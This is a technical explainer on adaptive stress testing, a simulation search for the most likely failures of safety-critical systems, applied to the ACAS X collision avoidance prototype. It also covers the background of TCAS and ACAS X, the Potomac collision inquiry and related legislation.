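# Adaptive stress testing: from aircraft collision avoidance to self-driving cars and other systems

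## What adaptive stress testing searches for and how the search is set up

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding the most likely way a safety-critical system can fail. Engineers run the system in a simulator and let a search algorithm choose the chance events around it, such as gusts, sensor errors or another pilot's manoeuvres. The algorithm looks for the most probable sequence of these events that ends in a failure, such as a collision. It usually uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. The search produces a specific run that engineers can replay second by second to see what went wrong.

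Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell airline pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The team came from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, NASA Ames and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Researchers have since used the method on other aircraft software, self-driving cars, a ferry and language models.

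### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest way to find failures in a simulator is direct Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the simulator many times, drawing chance events at random with their real-world probabilities, and keeping the runs that end in failure. This is hard to improve on for a system early in development, which fails often, but a mature system fails so rarely that finding one failure takes far more simulation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so a simulation of ordinary traffic would have to cover eight or nine years of flying by the entire fleet to contain one collision, on average.

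Testers save most of that effort by starting each run shortly before two aircraft would meet. They also count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, instead of impacts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that one version of ACAS X had an NMAC in about one of every 5,700 runs, based on nearly six million simulated encounters. Direct sampling can estimate a rate that high, but the rate is an average over many starting positions, and failure from any single position can be far rarer. The paper also compares AST with direct sampling on 100 pairs of converging aircraft, giving both methods equal computing time on a laptop. AST found more NMACs as the time allowance grew, while direct sampling found none.

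In a small example, two aircraft fly towards each other, 300 ft apart in altitude, with three time steps left before they pass. The avoidance software treats 300 ft as enough and issues no instruction. In each step, turbulence and the pilots' small corrections close the gap by a random amount, which is negative if the gap widens. The amounts are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 25 ft. The run fails if the gap is under 100 ft when the aircraft pass.

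A failure therefore occurs only when three random amounts add up to more than 200 ft. Their sum has a standard deviation of 25 × √3, or about 43 ft, so 200 ft is 4.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about 1.9 in a million. Random sampling needs some 520,000 runs on average to produce a single failure. Even a million runs have about a one in seven chance of producing none, and collecting a hundred failures would take around 52 million runs. A computer can do that many runs of this toy model quickly, but a realistic simulator is much slower because it has to simulate sensors, pilots, flight dynamics and the avoidance software at every step.

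Direct sampling also makes no use of near misses. Even after a run that ends with a gap of only 120 ft, the next run is sampled independently. Longer runs make this worse, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. With only ten distinguishable disturbances per step, three steps allow 1,000 paths and fifty steps allow 10<sup>50</sup>. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to score how close each run came to failing and use the scores to guide the search.

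### The parts of a stress test

The *system under test* is the software or controller whose failures the tester is looking for, here the avoidance software. The *simulator* runs it together with a model of its surroundings: the other aircraft, the sensors, the pilots and the air. At each discrete time step, the system reads its sensors and responds, and the surroundings change, partly because of that response and partly by chance. The chance inputs are called *disturbances*, and can include the strength of the wind or the movements of a pedestrian or another car. In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances were the manoeuvres that pilots make of their own accord. A *path* is the sequence of states and disturbances in one complete run.

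A *disturbance model* gives the probability of each disturbance, which may depend on the simulator's current state. Testers build the model from expert judgement or fit it to recorded data. The chance of failure depends heavily on this model. In the example, raising the standard deviation from 25 to 30 ft makes failure about 31 times as likely. The assumption that disturbances are independent matters even more. If the same random amount is used in all three steps, as it might be for an aircraft in a steady downdraught, the chance of failure rises from 1.9 in a million to about 1 in 260. The standard formulation of AST assumes that disturbances are independent over time. A tester who knows that gusts persist can include the last gust in the simulator's state, so that the probability of the next gust depends on it.

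The *failure event* is the set of states that the tester defines in advance as failures. A state is either a failure or not, so a gap of 99 ft counts the same as a gap of zero.

The *solver* is the algorithm that chooses the disturbances and learns from the results. It treats the simulator as a *black box*, meaning it runs the simulator without using its inner workings. It needs only three commands, which reset the simulator to its starting state, advance it by one step, and report whether the run is over. After each step, the simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. Because the solver needs so little from the simulator, AST can handle software far too large for formal verification, the family of techniques that prove mathematically that a system cannot violate a requirement. However, AST does not provide such a proof. If the solver finds no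 failure, the system may be unable to fail from that starting state, or the solver may have missed the failure.

### The most likely failure path

Write $x_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ for the state of the simulator, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ for the likelihood that the disturbance model assigns, and $E$ for the failure event. A run ends at time $T$. AST looks for the disturbances that solve

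$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E .$$

Adaptive stress testing searches for the path to failure whose disturbances have the highest combined likelihood. Because the disturbances are independent, this likelihood is the product of their individual likelihoods.

AST searches for the most likely failure, whereas falsification accepts any failure. Lee and colleagues justify this focus on likelihood with a driving example. An oncoming car can always swerve into the test car's lane too late for any controller to avoid a crash, so finding that failure teaches an engineer very little. Because some failure is nearly always possible, it is more useful to know which one is most likely.

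The three-step example can be solved without a search. The normal density for a disturbance of $x$ feet is proportional to $e^{-x^2/1250}$, where 1,250 is twice the square of the 25 ft standard deviation, so the product over three steps is largest when the sum of the squared disturbances is smallest. The disturbances must add up to 200 ft. Replacing two unequal disturbances with their average keeps the total the same and lowers the sum of squares, so the most likely path spreads the 200 ft evenly, at 66.7 ft a step. The table compares this path with others by the natural logarithm of their likelihood relative to a run with no disturbance.

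| Gap closed in each step (ft) | Final gap (ft) | Failure | Log-likelihood relative to no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 300 | no | 0 |
| 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 100 | yes, just | −10.7 |
| 100, 50, 50 | 100 | yes, just | −12.0 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0 | yes | −24.0 |
| 200, 0, 0 | 100 | yes, just | −32.0 |

(The paths marked "just" need slightly more than the amounts shown.) A single jump of 200 ft and the even spread end at the same gap, but the even spread is about 1.8 billion times as likely. Either would be a valid result for a falsification search.

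The most likely failure only just reaches the 100 ft line, because closing any farther would make it less likely and gain nothing. It is also reasonably representative of failures that occur by chance. In the rare random runs that fail, the average closing is about 70 ft a step, close to that of the most likely failure.

For continuous disturbances, $p$ is a probability density, so a path's likelihood is not a probability. The best failing path in the example has a density of roughly 10<sup>−10</sup>, while the probability of failure is 1.9 in a million. The ACAS X tests produced densities such as 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, which Lee and colleagues use only to compare paths with one another. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This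 bound applies to individual paths, not to the total probability of failure, which depends on how many failing paths there are.

### The search as a Markov decision process

Real simulators have no formula to minimise by hand, so AST recasts the problem as a Markov decision process, which general-purpose learning algorithms can work on. This is a mathematical model of making a series of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of *states*, each a full description of the situation at one moment; *actions*; *transition probabilities*, the chances of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state; and a *reward*, a number that the decision-maker receives at each step. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. "Markov" refers to the assumption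 that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

In AST the decision-maker is the solver, and its actions are the disturbances. The state is everything in the simulator, from the positions of the aircraft to the internal memory of the avoidance software, and each tick of the simulator is one transition. AST trains the adversary and treats the software being tested as part of the environment, whereas most reinforcement learning trains the program that people want to succeed.

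For the two aircraft, the state is the current gap and the number of steps left. The Stanford AI Lab explains in an introduction to such methods that the Markov assumption allows the solver to choose each disturbance from the current state alone. Suppose the first step has closed 100 ft, which lowers the log-likelihood by 8.0. Another 100 ft remain and two steps are left, so the best continuation is 50 ft and 50 ft, which lowers it by another 4.0. Given the value of the best continuation from every state, a solver can decide one step at a time without comparing whole paths. If there is no formula for those values, it has to estimate them from simulated runs, which is what reinforcement learning does.

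The order of the disturbances matters once the software reacts to them. If the software orders a climb, restoring a safe distance, whenever the gap is below 200 ft with a step still to go, the even spread no longer causes a failure, because it leaves a gap of 167 ft after two steps and triggers the climb. The sequence 100, 50, 50 also triggers it. The sequence 50, 50, 100 keeps the gap from falling below 200 ft until the last step, when it is too late for the software to respond. This sequence is now the most likely failure. It scores 12.0 below no disturbance, and an engineer can learn from it that the software's weak spot is a late, fairly large movement.

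Markov decision processes often include a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. AST sets it to 1, meaning no discount, because the log-likelihood of a late disturbance has to count as much as that of an early one. With a factor of 0.9, the original example would give steps of about 60, 66 and 74 ft, with the larger disturbances coming later because their penalties are discounted more. That path is slightly less likely than the one with equal steps.

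The solver can be any reinforcement learning algorithm that works from samples. The ACAS X team used a form of tree search adapted to software whose internal state is hidden, and later work on cars used deep reinforcement learning.

### The reward

The reward has to make the solver want what the objective asks for. The standard version is

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure event}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

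$R_E$ is the *event reward*, a nonnegative constant that the solver receives when it reaches a failure. It does not depend on how bad the failure is.

The *miss distance* $d$ measures how close a run without failure came to failing, and it is subtracted from the solver's reward. In the ACAS X tests it was the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Lee and colleagues first wrote down a reward of minus infinity for every run without a failure, which matches the objective exactly but is nearly useless in practice. In the three-step example, about 999,998 of every million random runs would receive the same infinite penalty, and the solver could not distinguish a final gap of 110 ft from one of 400 ft. The team observed that the search then amounts largely to Monte Carlo sampling. Replacing the infinite penalty with the miss distance gives a higher reward to runs that come closer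 to failure, which helps guide the search.

The *log-likelihood* is the reward at every step before the end. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, whereas the objective multiplies likelihoods. The logarithm bridges the two because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

The sum of the log-likelihoods and the product of the likelihoods put paths in the same order, because a larger positive number has a larger logarithm. The even spread has a likelihood 1.8 billion times that of the single jump, and its log-likelihood is 21.3 higher.

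For normal disturbances, each logarithm also contains a constant, −4.1 in the example. The constant cancels when all paths have three steps, but not when a failure can end a run early, because paths then differ in length. Its value depends on whether the tester measures disturbances in feet or metres, so the choice of unit can change whether a short failure ranks above a long one.

Lee and colleagues derive the equivalence between reward and objective a little differently, but their derivation contains a slip. They start from the return, which is the sum of the log-likelihoods plus either $R_E$ or $-d$. In the last line they replace the sum with the product of the likelihoods, leave $R_E$ and $-d$ unchanged, and put an equals sign between the two expressions, citing the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is concave, but its curvature is irrelevant here, and the two expressions are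 not equal. With $R_E$ at zero, the even spread has a return of −23.1 by the first expression and about 10<sup>−10</sup> by the second.

Paths that all fail rank in the same order whether the reward uses the product of probabilities or the sum of their logarithms, because each path collects the same $R_E$. The two expressions can disagree when only one of the paths fails. The product is so small that almost any miss penalty outweighs it, so that version almost always favours the failure. The sum of logarithms, which solvers maximise, can run to tens or hundreds, enough to outweigh the miss penalty and rank the path that does not fail higher.

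### When the best-paid path is not a failure

Set $R_E$ to zero in the three-step example, and let the solver lose a fixed amount $w$ for every foot by which the final gap exceeds 100 ft. If the disturbances close $c$ feet in all, spread evenly, then the return of a run that falls short of failure, again counted from no disturbance, is

$$-\frac{c^2}{3750} - w\,(200 - c).$$

Each extra foot the aircraft close reduces the miss penalty by $w$ but also lowers the likelihood term, by an amount that grows with the disturbances. Close to the failure line, that amount reaches 2 × 200 / 3,750, or about 0.107 per foot. If $w$ is smaller than that, closing the last few feet lowers the return, and the path with the highest return stops short of failure. With $w$ at 0.05, the best path closes 94 ft and leaves the aircraft 206 ft apart. Its return is −7.7, compared with −10.7 for the most likely failure.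 A perfect solver would report this harmless run, and a tester might conclude that the software is safe.

The choice of distance unit can cause this. The standard reward subtracts $d$ without scaling it, so $w$ is 1 if $d is in feet, which is ample, but about 0.0003 if $d$ is in kilometres, in which case the best path closes the distance by roughly half a foot. The critical value of $w$ also depends on how $d$ is defined. If $d$ is the whole gap between the aircraft, a run that crosses the line immediately avoids a further 100 ft of penalty, and the critical value drops to about 0.041.

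A large enough event reward removes the problem. In the example, any $R_E$ above 10.7 is enough, whatever the miss penalty, because no run without a failure can score above zero. In general, $R_E$ has to exceed the gap in log-likelihood between an undisturbed run and the most likely failure. Nobody knows that gap before the search has found the failure, so testers set $R_E$ generously high. Koren and colleagues instead score a failure as zero and subtract a large fixed penalty plus a weighted miss distance from any run without one, so that even a very unlikely failure ranks above a miss. They set the fixed penalty at 10,000 and the weight at 1,000 for a pole-balancing controller, and at 100,000 and 10,000 for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

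Corso and colleagues describe the same choice for optimisation methods in general. The objective can count likelihood only once a run has failed, which always ranks failures first, or it can combine closeness to failure and likelihood in a weighted score, which may be easier to optimise. The weighted score carries the same risk as a small miss penalty, because the undisturbed run scores highest if likelihood has too much weight.

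The reward needs the miss distance as well as the fixed penalty, because the fixed penalty alone would guide the solver no better than the infinite one did. But the miss distance can also mislead the solver. In the version of the example where the software orders a climb below 200 ft, closing the gap quickly in the first two steps triggers the climb and ends far from failure, while closing it more slowly leads to failure. Koren and colleagues warn that AST can settle on a locally good path and miss a better one. The path AST returns is the best the solver found in the time available, and it may be less likely than the true optimum.

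## ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system the method was built to test

Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners at least three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 ft apart vertically. When that separation fails, an onboard system tells the pilots to climb or descend in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision. Since the early 1990s that system has been TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The FAA developed ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, to succeed it.

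### How TCAS works and why the FAA wanted a successor

Work on an onboard collision avoidance system began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed another 226, and in 1987 Congress ordered the FAA to require such a system on large airliners. The first commercial TCAS units flew in 1990, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007), and airlines had until the end of 1993 to install them.

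TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft once a second. Each aircraft's transponder replies with its altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance from the delay of the reply. The software then extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close to each other, the pilots hear a *traffic advisory* ("traffic, traffic"), which tells them to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, they hear a *resolution advisory* (RA) 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical rate.

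Hand-written rules select the RA in two steps. The software first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that still gives enough separation. For example, an aircraft descending at 1,000 ft a minute may only need to slow its descent to 500 ft a minute. If the situation worsens, TCAS can *strengthen* the advisory, from a climb at 1,500 ft a minute to one at 2,500, or *reverse* it, from climb to descend. Two aircraft with TCAS coordinate over a data link so that one goes up and the other down. If both choose the same direction at once, the one with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other reverses.

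On 1 July 2002 two aircraft with working TCAS units collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had told a Russian airliner to climb and a DHL cargo jet to descend. The Russian crew instead obeyed a controller who told them to descend, while the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS might have prevented the collision by reversing its instructions. But the Russian aircraft had priority, and its TCAS kept projecting its path as if the crew were climbing, which appeared to give enough separation. Kuchar and Drumm found that giving the DHL jet priority would probably not have helped either, because another rule blocked reversals when the aircraft were within 100 ft of each other vertically.

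Pilots often don't respond to advisories as the rules assume. In radar data from the Boston area in 2005 and 2006, they reacted as quickly and strongly as assumed to only 13% of climb advisories, and in 24% of cases they moved the opposite way. Some had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary.

Many advisories were unnecessary. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that about half of the RAs recorded in the United States over several years came from aircraft deliberately flying 500 ft apart in altitude, with the pilots keeping watch by eye. The FAA expected satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together, which would produce still more alerts. Revising the rules was slow because changing one could affect both collision risk and the alert rate in ways that were hard to predict.

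### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table of numbers that a computer works out in advance. Much of the approach came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had worked on TCAS since the 1970s. Mykel Kochenderfer, then at the laboratory, and three co-authors described the approach in an early report for the FAA, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010). The FAA then brought together a team of organisations to develop the system.

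The table comes from a Markov decision process, the framework that AST also uses. Here the avoidance system is the decision-maker and its advisories are the actions. In the airliner version, ACAS Xa, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely apart horizontally. The other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot's reaction time also varies. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) carries a large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one, which discourages advisories when the risk is low.

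*Dynamic programming* finds the advisory with the lowest expected cost in every state by working backwards. It starts at the moment the aircraft would meet, when the cost is high if they are at the same altitude and zero if they are well apart. It then moves back one time step. For each state and each advisory, it averages the costs of the states that could come next, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the advisory. The lowest total becomes the cost of that state, and the calculation moves back another step. In 2012 a desktop computer could do this in about ten minutes for a model with up to 10 million states. The resulting table was about 300 MB.

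In flight, noisy sensors leave the true state uncertain, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process. ACAS X solves it approximately. The computer builds the table as if the state were always known, and in flight the system averages the table's costs over the states the aircraft might be in.

As a made-up example, suppose the sensors give a 70% chance that the other aircraft is slightly above and a 30% chance that it is slightly below. Descending has a cost of 1 if the other aircraft is above and 20 if it is below, climbing has the reverse costs, and issuing no advisory has a cost of 6 either way. The expected costs are 6.7 for descending, 14.3 for climbing and 6 for no advisory, so the system waits. If a later measurement raises the 70% to 90%, the expected cost of descending falls to 2.9 and the system tells the pilots to descend. The approximation can make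 waiting look better than it is, because the table's costs are computed as if all uncertainty about the state will vanish at the next step.

The real table also sometimes favours waiting. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still some way apart, it can be best to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS, which had no such delay.

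Some requirements are hard to build into the table, so ACAS X applies penalties during the flight, for instance to discourage descents near the ground. It also keeps the TCAS method of coordination, because aircraft with the two systems will fly alongside each other for years. One aircraft chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". ACAS X on the receiving aircraft then heavily penalizes every advisory that would violate that instruction. With several intruders, ACAS X looks up each one separately and picks the advisory whose worst outcome is least bad.

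Katz and colleagues point out that the table makes updates easier, since manufacturers can load a new table without rewriting code. But nobody can check millions of entries by reading them, and the table is optimal only for the aircraft and pilots in the model. The developers therefore had to test how the whole system behaved.

### What simulations, proofs and flight tests could find

The main tests used an *encounter model*, a statistical model of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. Lincoln Laboratory built the model from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. It consists of two Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on the others. One generates the starting situation, accounting for the link between altitude and speed, and the other generates the changes from each moment to the next. Testers can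 produce as many realistic encounters as they want by sampling randomly from both networks.

The standard safety measure is the *risk ratio*:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without it})}.$$

A risk ratio of 0.01 means that the system cuts the number of NMACs to one hundredth of what it would be without the system. In the 2012 comparison, the risk ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, which is 46% lower. The article also gives the improvement in safety as 54%, but that is the share of the TCAS risk that remained with ACAS X.

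In 2015 Lee and colleagues published results from 1.5 million simulated encounters in which both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. The risk ratio was 0.008 for TCAS and 0.0028 for ACAS X, which is 65% lower, and ACAS X also alerted less often. These ratios are much lower than those of 2012, but the difference does not measure progress because the two studies tested different prototypes. Collision risk also depends heavily on whether one or both aircraft carry a system. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it and about 62 when both do and their pilots follow the advisories.

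The 2012 tests also counted advisories in situations that are normally safe. For aircraft passing 500 ft apart in altitude, the number fell from 42,079 with TCAS to 18,598 with ACAS X, and for those 1,000 ft apart, from 2,023 to 444. For aircraft approaching parallel runways, it rose from 7,580 to 10,363 because the developers had not included such approaches in the model used to compute the table. The team also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from radar recordings. TCAS had issued an alert in all of them, so the replays could show which alerts ACAS X would remove, but not the encounters in which only ACAS X would alert.

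The risk ratio does not distinguish NMACs that the system failed to prevent from those it caused by sending an aircraft the wrong way. If 1,000 encounters would end in an NMAC without any system, a risk ratio of 0.0028 means about three NMACs with one. Engineers need to see the individual failures to tell which kind they are, and random simulation produces few of them.

Testers had also built difficult encounters by hand. For TCAS, they varied a few quantities, such as speeds and vertical rates, in head-on encounters. These tests can produce NMACs, but only of the kinds the testers thought to include, and it is hard to tell how likely each one is in real traffic.

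Two groups applied formal verification to ACAS X. Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou used *probabilistic model checking*, in which software examines every state and path of a discrete-state model and computes the probabilities of different outcomes. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a *theorem prover*, software that constructs mathematical proofs. Their model used differential equations to describe the motion of the aircraft and represented changes of advisory as jumps between modes.

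These methods consider every possibility within a model, including those that random sampling would almost never reach. But the complete system has too many variables for these methods to handle, so both groups worked with simplified versions. A proof about a simplified version does not rule out failures caused by the parts left out, such as the software's hidden internal state or interactions among sensors, pilots and two coordinating systems. Researchers later compressed the ACAS X table into neural networks, which became an early test case for software that proves properties of such networks, for example that the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below.

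Flight tests included real conditions that models leave out, but they covered few situations. During development, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, all designed to keep the aircraft safely apart. The results helped the team correct its simulators and identify performance problems. Pilots later flew with ACAS Xa in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months, and this evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software.

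Researchers added AST to these checks while the FAA was still developing ACAS X. Kochenderfer had moved to Stanford by the time of the first AST paper, but Lincoln Laboratory remained involved through Michael Owen, and NASA Ames through Guillaume Brat. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory joined the later work, and one of its researchers, Ryan Gardner, had also worked on the theorem-proving study. As members of the ACAS X validation team, the AST researchers received prototypes from the FAA and reported the failures they found to the developers.

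### From approval to the Potomac collision

RTCA, the US body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, published the standard for ACAS Xa in October 2018 (RTCA, 2018). Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published a matching standard, *ED-256* (2018), the same month. The FAA began accepting applications for approval of ACAS Xa units in February 2020, and in March 2022 it stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II, the version of TCAS that issues RAs.

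Manufacturers were slow to respond. Pat Maggard of the FAA said in September 2023 that the agency had received no applications to approve an ACAS Xa unit, according to the slides for *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023). European rules did not yet allow the system. By early 2026 US and European regulators had acted to permit it, FlightGlobal reported, but US airlines could still use TCAS.

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet operating for American Airlines collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no RA. The system worked as designed, because TCAS suppresses RAs below 900 ft when an aircraft is descending, mainly to avoid unnecessary alerts near airports.

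The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, simulated the encounter with versions of ACAS X (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). With ACAS Xa on the jet, the traffic advisory came eight seconds earlier, but there was still no RA, because ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits as TCAS. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 ft, the risk of an NMAC fell by more than 90%. That figure does not count the unnecessary alerts the change would cause during ordinary landings, and the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether it could safely lower the limits.

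The investigators also simulated the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a rotorcraft version still in development, and found that it cut the risk by more than half without any change to the jet's equipment. At an NTSB hearing in July 2025, an FAA official had said that a prototype of ACAS Xr would have warned the helicopter crew 73 seconds before the collision. Most helicopters do not even carry TCAS, according to The Air Current.

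The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on all new and existing aircraft that must currently carry TCAS, and ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the ACAS Xr standard is ready. The debate in Congress centred on ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. ACAS X needs ADS-B In, but ADS-B In alone does not give pilots instructions for avoiding a collision.

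In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In on most aircraft that already broadcast their position. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, and in February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed to pass (FOX 5 DC, *What is the ROTOR Act?*). In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. A pilots' association praised the bill's support for fitting airliners with next-generation collision avoidance systems (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*).

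On 17 November 2026, leaders from both chambers announced an agreement in principle that includes an ADS-B In requirement, but they had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the ROTOR Act, hoped to pass the final law before the end of the year, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

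## Finding near mid-air collisions in the ACAS X prototype

In 2015 Lee and colleagues used AST to look for encounters in which an early prototype of ACAS X failed to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The FAA gave them the prototype as a compiled program. They could reset it, move it forward one second at a time and read the advisory it issued, but could not see or copy its internal state. The final version of *Adaptive Stress Testing*, their 2020 journal paper, describes the same experiments in more detail.

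### Returning to an earlier moment without seeing the state

The solver was a tree search, which repeatedly returns to an earlier moment in the encounter and tries a different continuation. A tree search normally saves the state at each moment and reloads it later, but this one could not because part of the program's internal state was inaccessible.

The researchers got around this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. These come from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting value (the *seed*) into a sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In AST, the solver chooses a seed for each second of the encounter, and that seed determines what the pilots do in that second. Nothing else in this simulator was random, so a list of seeds determined the whole encounter, including what happened inside the avoidance software.

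To return to the situation that followed the seeds 4821, 77 and 9034, for example, the solver resets the simulator and steps it forward with those seeds in the same order. The search tree stores the list of seeds in place of the hidden state. This also works for large simulators with many components that each keep their own state, as long as every component draws its random numbers from the generator that the solver controls.

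Picking seeds uniformly at random produces disturbances at their natural frequencies, because the simulator still draws each disturbance from the disturbance model. But seeds with similar values don't produce systematically similar disturbances, so the solver cannot make a promising manoeuvre a little gentler by adjusting its seed and can only try more seeds.

This makes extreme disturbances hard to find. A solver that tries 300 seeds at one step typically draws nothing rarer than a 1-in-300 event. In the three-step example from the first section, a step that closes at least 66.7 ft comes up about once in 260 draws, while a single jump of 200 ft practically never does. The search is therefore better at finding failures that build up over several moderately unlikely steps, which are also more likely than failures caused by one extreme step.

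### The tree search, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) became widely known through programs that play the board game Go. Here, the root of the search tree is the start of the encounter. Each branch is a seed the solver has tried, and each node is the situation a list of seeds leads to. For every branch, the solver records how many runs have taken it and the average return of those runs from that point on.

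Each run starts at the root and moves down the tree. When the solver chooses among the branches at a node, it takes the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} .$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average return of branch $a$ at node $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the solver has taken the branch. The second term is the *exploration bonus*, which is large for branches with few visits. The constant $c$ scales the bonus, and the ACAS X team set it to 100.

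Suppose a node has had 50 visits. Seed A has an average return of −1,500 over 20 runs, and seed B has −1,590 over 2 runs. The bonus is 44 for A and 140 for B, giving scores of −1,456 and −1,450. The solver picks B despite its worse average because two runs are weak evidence.

With so many possible seeds, a solver that always tried new ones first would never return to a good branch. *Progressive widening* prevents this. The solver adds a new seed at a node only if the node has fewer than $kN(s)^{\alpha}$ seeds, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node. With the team's settings, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the limit is about 4 seeds after 10 visits, 25 after 100 and 320 after 2,000, so the average number of visits per seed rises from about three to about six. A smaller $\alpha$ would give the solver fewer seeds but a better estimate of each.

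When a run reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, the solver adds it as a new node, a step called *expansion*. The solver then finishes the run with random seeds. This *rollout* amounts to direct Monte Carlo sampling from that point.

At the end of the run, the solver updates every branch it took:

$$Q \leftarrow Q+\frac{q-Q}{N},$$

where $q$ is the sum of the rewards collected from that branch onwards and $N$ now includes the new run. If the third run through seed B returns −1,200, its average rises from −1,590 to −1,460, and the solver will favour it more.

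The averages guide the search, but the goal of AST is to find the single best path. That path often occurs during a rollout, which the tree does not store, so the 2020 version of the algorithm keeps the list of seeds from the best run so far and returns it at the end.

In the 2015 paper, the solver runs a full search, commits to the seed with the highest average, moves forward one second and searches again. With 2,000 runs per search and up to 50 seconds per encounter, one encounter could take 100,000 runs. The 2020 article instead describes a single search of 2,000 runs. The two papers give the same settings and results, so it is unclear which procedure produced the results.

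The difference affects how much of the encounter the solver can steer. With these settings, a single search of 2,000 runs would extend the tree only about halfway through a 50-second encounter, even if the solver returned to its best branch whenever it could. Random rollouts would determine the rest of the encounter. Searching again at every second lets the solver steer the whole encounter but takes up to 50 times as much computation.

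### The simulated encounters

The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and 100 among three. Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model supplied the starting positions for the pairs. The groups of three started evenly spaced on a circle, heading for the centre, and would have met there after about 40 seconds if none had turned. Every aircraft carried the same ACAS X prototype, and the sensors had no noise.

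The disturbances were the changes in speed, vertical rate and turn rate that pilots make when they have no advisory to follow. The pilots always complied with resolution advisories (RAs) from ACAS X, responding five seconds after a first RA and three seconds after any change to it. During the first five seconds they flew as before, so the search could still make them climb or descend. After that, it controlled only their speed and turns.

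### What went wrong with two aircraft

The search found an NMAC from 18 of the 100 starting positions. This is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails, because the search picks disturbances to cause a failure. The other 82 positions may also be unsafe, because the solver can miss failures.

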